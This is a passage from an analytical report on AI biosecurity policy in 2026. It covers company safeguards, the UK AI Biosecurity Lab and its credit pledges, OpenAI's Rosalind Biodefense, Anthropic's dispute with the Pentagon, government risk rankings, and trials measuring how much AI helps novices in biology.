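The two explanations are harder to separate from April onwards. By the time OpenAI designated Astra Critical, officials had questioned companies, forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model and consulted three developers on a draft framework. The Hugging Face attack had also shown what OpenAI's models could do outside a test environment. Both explanations predict tighter cyber controls in September, so the Critical designation isn't evidence for one over the other.

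Biology is a better comparison because officials had turned their attention elsewhere for several months. Anthropic had very strict biological restrictions during that quiet period, between April and August, and loosened them as the White House was becoming interested again. If alarm in Washington determined investment, the restrictions should have weakened during the quiet period and recovered once interest returned. Anthropic's policy change is limited evidence against that explanation because it involves only one company.

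This is a weaker test than it looks, because a company that dropped its biological protections after the White House turned to cyber would still have had to explain itself to several other authorities. By 2026 California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both applied, and both cover help with CBRN weapons. CAISI still had testing agreements with the main developers, and the British institute was still trying to break their biological safeguards.

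The increase in biological work in September is hard to explain by demonstrated capability, because companies had seen steady improvement but no biological event comparable to Mythos. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told the Financial Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology usually requires slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND explained that nobody can safely run the most direct test, because it would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

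A tester can give a model a copy of a real computer system and see whether it breaks in, but in biology the tester must infer the danger from questions, plans and harmless laboratory tasks. A developer that waited for an equally clear demonstration in biology might learn of the ability only from an attack, so "following capability" there has to mean acting earlier and on less evidence. To outsiders, this looks much the same as acting for the sake of appearances.

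Developers and their advisers seem to have taken the alarm over cyber risk as a warning about biology. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, expected a "Mythos moment" for biology within the next year. In June Amodei said that the industry had benefited from seeing the problem arise in cyber first, and that scientific uses would need trusted-access programmes too. He thought these could build on pharmaceutical companies' existing procedures for handling dangerous material.

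This forecast rests on an analogy that could fail. Software can find and exploit a flaw in minutes, whereas biological work depends on materials, equipment and organisms that often don't behave as planned. A sudden jump like the one in cyber may never come, or may come later, when companies have automated more laboratories. But the forecast explains why developers increased their biological work in September without a new demonstration of danger or a new federal duty. White House officials appear to have drawn the same lesson from Mythos, so their August initiative and the companies' September effort could have arisen without either causing the other.

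## Company contributions to government biodefence

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are offering credits for their own models, which the lab will use mainly to detect outbreaks and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The £200 million is therefore poor evidence of how much they invest in biological safeguards, and developers rarely give a figure for their biological work.

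### What the companies pledged

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Its contributors are offering quite different things:

| Contributor | Offer | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Compute and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
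| Anthropic | Model credits, trusted access and dedicated technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly access to Gemini and specialised science models | None |
| Basecamp Research, a London company that makes AI models for biology | Access to its models, and technical expertise | None |

The companies' £200 million is in credits, which the lab can spend on using the two companies' models, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). None of it is cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, so only a third of the £300 million headline total is money that the lab can spend on salaries or laboratory equipment.

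Anthropic's pledge of "up to" a stated amount sets a maximum but no minimum, and the amount also covers access and staff time, which are harder to price than credits. Google DeepMind has promised only that it "will look to provide" access to its models. The government's announcement doesn't specify how many years the pledges cover or whether unused credits expire.

### What the credits may cost the companies

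A company that gives away credits pays only for the computing when someone uses them, which normally costs less than the list price. Its cost is roughly the face value of the credits, multiplied by the share that the lab uses and by the cost of serving a request as a share of its price.

If the lab used half of a £100 million allowance, and serving a request cost the company 40% of what a customer would pay, the company would spend £100 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = £20 million. If the lab used the whole allowance while the company's data centres were full, the donated work would displace paying customers and the cost would be close to £100 million. The percentages are illustrative because neither company has published the figures needed to choose between these cases.

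The lab may have trouble using all the credits. If it employed 100 people, about as many as UK AISI, and the pledges lasted four years, £200 million in credits would come to £500,000 of model use per person per year. A team running many AI agents at once could use that much. But vaccine research also needs laboratories, materials and trials, and the lab has only half as much money for all of these as it has in AI credits.

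Even at face value, the pledges are small relative to the companies' spending. Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Its maximum pledge is worth about $134 million, or 1.1% of that, and may be spread over several years. The same sum matters much more to a government. The Star reported that CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

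### Biology's share of the British package

The lab belongs to a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which includes £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against priority pathogens. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the whole package, which comes to about £620 million without the companies' credits:

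| Purpose | Public money | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 27% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 21% |
| UK AISI | £120 million | 19% |
| Investment in British AI companies and procurement from them | £120 million | 19% |
| Economic research, chip design, local projects and a prize | £86 million | 14% |

Biosecurity got the largest share, although cyberattacks were the more immediate worry. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, The Straits Times reported. Ministers must have planned a package of this size well before the shutdowns, but by October they had received months of warnings about AI and hacking. The decision is consistent with a government ranking dangers by severity, as the head of MI5 had done earlier that month.

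Biology's lead is less certain once the rest of the Budget is included. Four days later, the Chancellor's plans included £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a unit to respond to AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The £154 million may include the £130 million already announced, but even then the two items total £194 million, more than biosecurity. UK AISI's £120 million could also go largely to cyber, judging by the posts it published in 2026.

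The companies' pledges favour biology much more clearly. If their credits are counted at face value, biosecurity gets £365 million, while none of the package's cyber projects has a comparable company commitment. OpenAI and Anthropic could have contributed to the cyber projects too, since both sell models that are good at finding software flaws. Perhaps nobody asked them to, or perhaps helping to find vaccines brings better publicity.

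### Restricting a model and building defences

A biological safeguard covers only one company's model, so it doesn't affect someone who uses another chatbot or downloads an open-weight model. Defensive work aims to make an outbreak less harmful however it began. A system that spots an unfamiliar virus in wastewater is just as useful if the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who never used AI.

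A classifier costs a company money and loses it customers, whereas free credits attract biologists, who learn to use its products. The credits are therefore weaker evidence that a company will give something up to reduce biological risk.

The British money clearly funds biodefence. The Cabinet Office gives the lab two initial tasks: detecting biological threats earlier and accelerating vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists another objective for the lab, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government wants the lab to study risks that AI creates, but the tasks in its announcement don't include testing or improving chatbot safeguards, which UK AISI already does.

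Contributing to government biodefence overlaps somewhat with investing in safeguards, because a company that offers a powerful biology model to outsiders has to control who gets it. OpenAI's contribution will come through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for vetted users of GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published six days after the British announcement, has sections on trust-based access and on biological and chemical safeguards. Vetting and monitoring users is an investment in safeguards, even if the purpose is to let scientists do more.

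Trusted access exempts the scientists from the classifiers that apply to ordinary accounts. This exemption is more valuable when the classifiers are stricter, so a company that restricts the public's use of its models for biology has created something it can offer to a government.

### OpenAI's biodefence work in the United States

OpenAI had been building relationships with American biodefence officials for more than a year before the British announcement. More than 50 government experts attended its biodefence summit in July 2025, the same month it first treated a product as High capability in biology. It introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and launched Rosalind Biodefense at the end of May.

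OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two ways the programme is meant to help people building defences. OpenAI sponsors access for selected developers making tools such as outbreak models and early-warning systems, and it covers their access costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. It also opens the model to American agencies and allied governments with public-health or biodefence missions.

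The first partners had specific uses for the model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining it with the laboratory's supercomputers to design and evaluate medical countermeasures, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use it in a system that screens modified enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, was applying it to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. No licensed vaccine existed for the strain, which created an urgent need unrelated to AI misuse.

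These were descriptions of work in progress, and the partners hadn't yet shown that the model produced a better vaccine or produced one sooner. In its June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and promises to measure both the risk of misuse and the benefit to defenders, and to distinguish "promising demonstrations from validated progress". Published results from Livermore or the Ebola work would be a good start toward validating the work.

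Federal policy directly influenced one of the programme's biological safeguards. OpenAI's plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research from the approved uses and takes the definition from President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research, even though the order placed no duty on AI developers. However, this safeguard covers only a product aimed partly at officials who have to follow the policy.

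OpenAI told Buntz that it had briefed the White House and several agencies on the programme by the time of the launch. It had also given briefings on biological risk in August, so some officials may have heard about both the danger and a product for dealing with it from the same company within three months. OpenAI may be right about both, but officials who rely on its briefings need someone else to check its claims, particularly after losing so many of their own biosecurity staff.

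The American programme has no published price and no new public institution to receive the help. OpenAI chooses which developers it sponsors. The British government is funding an organisation with its own scientists, who should be better able to judge what the models contribute.

### What each side gains

The most obvious gain for the companies is customers. Buntz notes that when OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, it already had a $200 million Defense Department pilot, deployments at three national laboratories and a deal to distribute its models through Amazon's cloud service for government. In October it extended sponsored access to university laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. A researcher who has built two years of work around one model has good reason to pay for it when the free access ends.

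In its June plan, OpenAI is fairly open about what it would like in return. It asks governments to identify priority missions, fund testing facilities, create secure environments for evaluation and modernise "procurement pathways", the rules agencies follow when they buy things. Each of these could help with an epidemic, and modernised procurement would also make it easier for OpenAI to sell to governments.

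The companies gain contact with officials too. The British initiative includes the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the military's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The new lab will also work with the medicines regulator and help inform rules for AI-designed medicines. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell AI to scientists, so they have a commercial interest in those rules. The advisory committee will need to keep the lab's advice separate from its donors' interests.

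British ministers get help from companies that have no domestic equivalent except Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned. They can also present £100 million of spending as a £300 million project. HM Treasury called the companies' credits "a vote of confidence" in Britain's leadership, which shows how readily a minister can turn a contribution to biodefence into good publicity for both the government and the companies.

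Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and formerly advised the prime minister on AI, praised the government's "foresight" in opening the lab (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*; the headline misprints pounds as euros). There is no evidence that Clifford arranged the pledge, but his move shows how easily the same people can advise a government on AI and then represent a developer to it. Similarly, a few biosecurity specialists advised both sides in 2023.

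### Dependence on the companies whose models raise the risk

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned that models like theirs could help someone make a biological weapon, and they are now offering governments those models for biodefence. Most outbreaks have nothing to do with AI, and no one has shown that a chatbot caused one, but the offer still creates a conflict of interest. A government that needs a company's models for disease surveillance may hesitate to restrict that company or to publish an embarrassing test of its safeguards.

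Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, makes a related argument in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the developers' views on safety are sincere, but that companies facing cheaper competitors also have commercial reasons for their positions. The same is probably true of biodefence, where OpenAI and Anthropic can want fewer people to die in epidemics and also want governments to get used to their products.

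OpenAI could also withdraw access, since its plan requires that it be able to "narrow or revoke access as circumstances change". This is sensible, because an approved user might later misuse the model, but it leaves the decision with the company. The US government could interfere as well, as it reportedly tried to do in September with British testers' access to new models. AI minister Kanishka Narayan, welcoming the package, said "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", but the lab's two largest company pledges are for such technology.

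Defenders of the arrangement can reasonably argue that no single company can shut the lab down, because it will have at least four suppliers, one of them British. The lab is a non-profit with public money, and the government hopes to add philanthropic funding. Britain is also paying for defences that don't depend on a chatbot. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) lists the opening of Moderna's vaccine manufacturing centre at Harwell and significant investment in a network of national biosecurity centres. Refusing the credits wouldn't make anyone's models less capable, and it would leave British scientists with weaker tools.

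Open-weight models are another option. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best of them were just over four months behind leading closed American models. The estimate concerns general ability, so the gap in biology could be larger. If the gap is similar, the lab could run a slightly older model on its own computers, and nobody could withdraw it. The estimate also strengthens the case for defensive work, because safeguards on closed models can't stop an attacker who is willing to wait a few months for a comparable open one.

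The lab's dependence on Claude will vary with what it builds. If it uses Claude to find a promising vaccine, it keeps the vaccine when the credits run out, but a national monitoring system that sends data to Claude every day will then need a new contract or a replacement for Claude. The lab could limit the problem by designing such systems to work with several models from the start and by budgeting for the full price of their computing.

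### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's relations with the American military in 2026 are a useful test of how much goodwill a company can earn through biological safeguards. Early that year the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit, and Anthropic sued.

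Anthropic had by then been running its strictest biological safeguards for nine months, and had built a nuclear classifier with the government's weapons specialists. Neither protected the company once it refused something the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic may still have built the biological safeguards mainly to win official favour, expecting them to help more than they did. The outcome is therefore stronger evidence about how much favour safeguards win than about why Anthropic invested in them.

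The dispute didn't end Anthropic's other work with the government. The White House discussions about Mythos and the renegotiated CAISI agreement both followed that spring. Officials probably renewed contact because Mythos made it urgent to talk to Anthropic, whatever they thought of its policies.

The dispute adds a risk for a government that relies on donated models, and having several suppliers only partly removes it. A company can refuse a use that officials consider lawful, or officials can cut the company off for reasons unrelated to the work its models are doing. A federal scientist using Claude to study a vaccine in February would have had to switch models because of a dispute over surveillance and weapons.

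## How risk assessments ranked biology against other misuse

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government published a ranking of the dangers from generative AI, which it said drew partly on intelligence assessments. Biological weapons weren't near the top. If Anthropic and OpenAI had followed this ranking, they would have built their strongest safeguards against hacking, fraud and fake images.

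### The British ranking of October 2023

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* covered about the next 18 months and sorted the risks into three groups. Officials judged that digital risks, such as cyberattacks, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, were the most likely and would have the highest impact. Political risks, mainly the manipulation and deception of the public, would grow to become as significant as digital risks. Physical risks would probably rise as AI spread into infrastructure.

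Officials also named six risks as the most significant. The last one listed was "weapon instruction", meaning advice on physical attacks, including those with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but they didn't say the list was ranked. They said terrorists might use AI to develop weapons and plan attacks but would "almost certainly" still be held back by their dependence on physical supply chains. They also thought other barriers, such as equipment and tacit knowledge, had been falling and that AI could speed this up.

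The 18-month horizon favours digital harms, because an attack that might happen once in several centuries will almost certainly not happen in that time, however bad it would be. Officials also didn't say whether "highest impact" meant the harm they expected or the worst harm they could imagine. The ranking therefore doesn't show that they thought a pandemic would be less serious than a wave of fraud.

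The entry on weapon instruction is the only one of the six that mentions AI companies' own safeguards. Developers were already working on a danger that the government's published assessment ranked as less likely than hacking and deception. A few weeks later, the same government opened an institute that made chemical and biological misuse one of its main subjects, alongside cyber. In Britain, neither the companies nor the government's testers set their priorities by likelihood alone.

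For *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society about AI and British national security. They concluded that generative AI could significantly amplify digital, physical and political risks. Officials could not take a finding this broad as an instruction to concentrate on biology.

### American studies of weapons and biology

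Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could help people make CBRN weapons, so the department's report couldn't show whether biology deserved more attention than fraud or hacking. The department delivered the report to the White House in April 2024 and released it in June.

According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security warned that AI, combined with gaps in biological and chemical regulation, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. Getting access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, though "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might lower it. Axios' *DHS* (2024) adds that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced fabricated information. The department recommended keeping sensitive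 data out of public training sets, overseeing remote-controlled laboratories more closely and, as Dille reported for MeriTalk, having outsiders red-team models, but none of these recommendations was enforceable.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office that wrote the report, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* why it had concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. She said that AI was further along in chemistry and biology than in nuclear work, that some models already contained relevant formulas, and that the Energy Department was writing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. Nover asked whether the choice reflected timing more than severity, and she replied that any threat from weapons of mass destruction is "low probability, but high impact".

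Callahan's reasons concern the state of the technology and the division of work between departments. They make it sensible for an official to start with biology, but they don't show that biology is the worst danger. She also said that studying AI had left her "more sanguine", because physically making these weapons remains hard and developers were cooperating.

The National Academies published the other study that Biden had ordered in March 2025, with funding from the Defense Department. Their committee examined biological design tools more than chatbots and asked how much such tools add to existing dangers. National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives a different answer for each of three kinds of design:

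- **Simple molecules such as toxins.** Existing tools could design these, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Changes to an existing pathogen.** Tools could model a few specific features, but they lacked the data to predict how a modified organism would behave.
- **An entirely new virus.** No tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do it.

The potentially most harmful design was therefore also the furthest from being achievable. The committee also emphasised that a biological design must be physically made before it can cause harm, whereas AI-generated misinformation and deepfakes are ready to use. One committee member wrote for The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian".

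Part of this assessment is already out of date, because the AI-engineered viruses that *Science* reported in August 2026 show that design tools can now do more than the committee found, although these viruses infect only bacteria. The committee had allowed for such advances by recommending an "if-then" strategy, which suits a fast-moving subject better than a fixed ranking does. Under this strategy, officials would name the datasets and abilities that would change the risk, watch for them, and reassess when one appears.

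The International AI Safety Report, which UK AISI publishes with the support of more than 30 nations, is the closest thing to a shared assessment. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks in the 2026 edition. Biology had joined the leading misuse risks, but this summary doesn't rank it above the other two. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could have the next national biodefence threat assessment examine engineered biology, though it still cautioned that AI-generated biological designs might not work.

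### Early trials on paper

Governments had few measurements of uplift in 2023. RAND ran a red-team exercise in which groups planned a biological attack with or without a language model. Casagrande's preliminary account of better operational planning was probably based on this exercise, but RAND's published results showed no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence.

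OpenAI tested 100 people with either GPT-4 or the internet alone and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, so the result did not show that the model was harmless. But the best comparative evidence was weak or negative when the White House and the first developers made biology a priority. They based their case on how capable the models seemed likely to become and how bad an attack would be.

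### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that began a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

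The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use a language model. They had to work out procedures and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

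The main outcome was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

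The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31) would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The difference was not statistically significant, but that falls well short of showing that AI made no difference.

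Other results lean towards a modest benefit:

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew the cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew the cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |
| Time to succeed with the cells | | About six days sooner |
| Steps at which a larger share of the group had succeeded | 1 of 22 | 21 of 22 |

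Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The upper end of the interval is the most useful part, because it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025 very unlikely.

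This was almost certainly the study that Anthropic was co-sponsoring in 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design. Their support for the trial counts in the developers' favour, because a company that wanted only to look responsible had little reason to pay for a trial that might undercut its own warnings. Still, Anthropic didn't relax its safeguards in response to the weak result. Its biological restrictions were unusually broad a few months later, and by then it was protecting more capable models than the trial had tested.

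### Why the laboratory novices gained so little

The same models had beaten virologists on written tests, and Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why novices benefited so little from them. Experts write the test questions using the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The models also often supplied incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People using AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

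Text also seems to teach manual skills poorly. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants may not have used the models well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. UK AISI reported that people who used AI more did do better in its own laboratory studies. In both cases participants chose how often to ask for help, so neither result shows what effect the help had.

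According to a later analysis mentioned in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trials like this understate the risk because tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than experts think. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow human cells, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to manage it. But if novices can learn such skills from free videos, the danger is greater than experts assumed and the chatbot accounts for a smaller share of it. That would strengthen the case for synthesis screening more than for classifiers.

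The trial's results were also out of date when they came out in February 2026, because developers had released better models by then. The trial had ended in August 2025. One of the people who ran it argues in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules and that researchers should run a new one every six months. The essay says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, not a shortage of money. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

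### Novices working at a computer

AI helped novices much more with tasks that required no physical lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Models working alone often did better than novices using them.

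Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The gain is still large, and the interval around the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

The design has some weaknesses, since only ten people answered the written questions and everyone knew whether they had AI. When the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper for one long virology task, the AI group's advantage disappeared. It scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for the group without AI. Much of AI's benefit on that task may have come from finding the right source, which a better search engine could also do.

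The most worrying claim, that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, is based on Zhang and colleagues' count of participants who gave no indication of difficulty in their written responses. Some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and others may have asked nothing that a safeguard should block, because test questions about biology aren't requests for a weapon. The figure suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely interfered with this kind of work, but it doesn't show how often they would have stopped an attacker.

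The two studies are reasonably consistent. By 2025, AI helped novices a lot with knowledge and analysis, and perhaps a little with laboratory work. The plan-writing trial behind Anthropic's ASL-3 decision measured help with knowledge and analysis, but the physical danger also depends on help with laboratory work.

The comparison with the internet may be going out of date. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial in which ten novices planned laboratory work with the company's new model and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. This comparison measures only what the new model adds to what people can already download, so the baseline changes as new open-weight models are released. The trial involved 20 people, five hours and no laboratory, and Reflection called its estimates uncertain, so the choice of baseline is more interesting than the scores.

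### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Boston trial before they were known. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks.

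Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. The virologists' error came mostly from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues later estimated a multiplier of 1.42, which is closer to the virologists' figure.

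Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the results of the trial. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

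The forecasters then imagined a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. They put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.7% given that result, and at 0.3% if AI made no such difference. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

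These numbers are less precise than they look. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although the answers were closer together in the second. Forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI has been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so those figures could be too low.

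### How the order changes when severity counts

The example below uses the forecasts to show how two reasonable people could rank the same dangers in opposite orders. Its figures for fraud and cyberattack are invented. The 0.4% for biology is the difference between the forecasters' 0.7% and 0.3%, and $1 trillion is the smallest loss that met their financial test for a large outbreak.

| Misuse of AI | Chance in one year | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss |
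|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices and fake messages | 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Cyberattack that shuts down vital services | 20% | $15 billion | $3 billion |
| Large outbreak that wouldn't have happened without AI | 0.4% | $1 trillion | $4 billion |

A ranking of misuse risks by likelihood puts fraud first and biology a distant last, much like the ranking British officials produced in 2023. Multiplying likelihood by severity exactly reverses the order, and neither ranking gets the facts wrong.

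The second ranking is fragile, though, because biology stays first only if AI adds more than 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outbreak (0.003 × $1 trillion = $3 billion). Below 0.2 points, it also falls behind fraud. The 0.4-point estimate depends on a fivefold gain in laboratory skill that no trial has found. After the Boston results, the forecasters' median estimate for all human-caused outbreaks was only 0.2%. Even if AI caused all of that risk, biology would only tie with fraud.

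Someone who considers biology the greatest risk can answer that $1 trillion is a minimum. If a typical large outbreak cost $5 trillion, an added 0.1 percentage points of annual risk would mean $5 billion a year in expected losses, and biology would again rank first. The ranking depends on the added chance of an outbreak and its cost. Nobody can measure either well, so honest experts disagree, and a company or an official can find a respectable estimate to support almost any priority.

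When deciding which safeguard to build first, a company should also consider how much harm each would prevent and how much each would hinder other users. Fraudulent messages look like ordinary business letters, while biological misuse is easier to block for the reason UK AISI gave. A developer could therefore reasonably build the biological classifier first even if it thought fraud did more harm.

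### Harms that are already happening

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2024 that attention to CBRN weapons had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI. It was concerned about commercial models that help with surveillance and choosing targets, where mistakes can kill civilians now. It regarded the biological scenarios as hypothetical and thought they had narrowed the debate to measures such as compute thresholds.

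Others make the same complaint about fraud, discrimination and harm to individual users. They can cite the 2023 British ranking, in which officials put digital harms first. There are also real cases of cyber misuse, whereas no known biological attack has depended on a chatbot. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which covers a 157-participant trial that UK AISI commissioned, refers to the first observed cases of cyber misuse.

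The usual reply is that a society can't wait for a pandemic before preparing for one. Callahan argued similarly that officials should set standards early, while the technology was immature. A bank can often refund a fraud victim and learn from the case, but a pandemic can't be reversed. This is a good reason to spend something on a danger that hasn't appeared yet, but it doesn't determine how much.

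It is also hard to show that work on biology took resources from other work. The biologists and engineers who build a classifier wouldn't otherwise be writing rules for military targeting. Officials' attention is more limited, and both the British and American institutes dropped or reduced their work on bias while keeping biology. But their governments had political reasons to cut the bias work and might have done so anyway. UK AISI also started work on fraud and child sexual abuse at the same time.

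Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports AI Now's argument more strongly than the trials do. Officials punished the company for limiting what the American military could do with Claude, but did not object to its limits on terrorists. Biological safeguards restrict people whom every government regards as enemies. Safeguards against harms that a government might itself commit lack that advantage, however strong the evidence for them.

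### Dangers beyond the lone novice

Other critics accept that biology matters but think that developers and their testers focus on the wrong kind of user. Most of the trials are designed around an amateur who uses a chatbot to try to make a virus. Someone with scientific training is more likely to succeed, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level biology may also benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that finds little uplift for beginners wouldn't detect this.

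Developers who concentrate on pandemics may also prepare poorly for smaller attacks that are more likely to happen. The National Academies found that tools could already help design toxins, which would harm far fewer people than a pandemic virus but are much closer to being practical. Homeland Security also warned about unintentional outcomes, and a search for malicious users would miss the careless researchers who might cause them.

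The boundary between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate specialised biology software on a user's behalf. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could run two tools, though few did so reliably. A better agent could let a person without much training use software written for experts.

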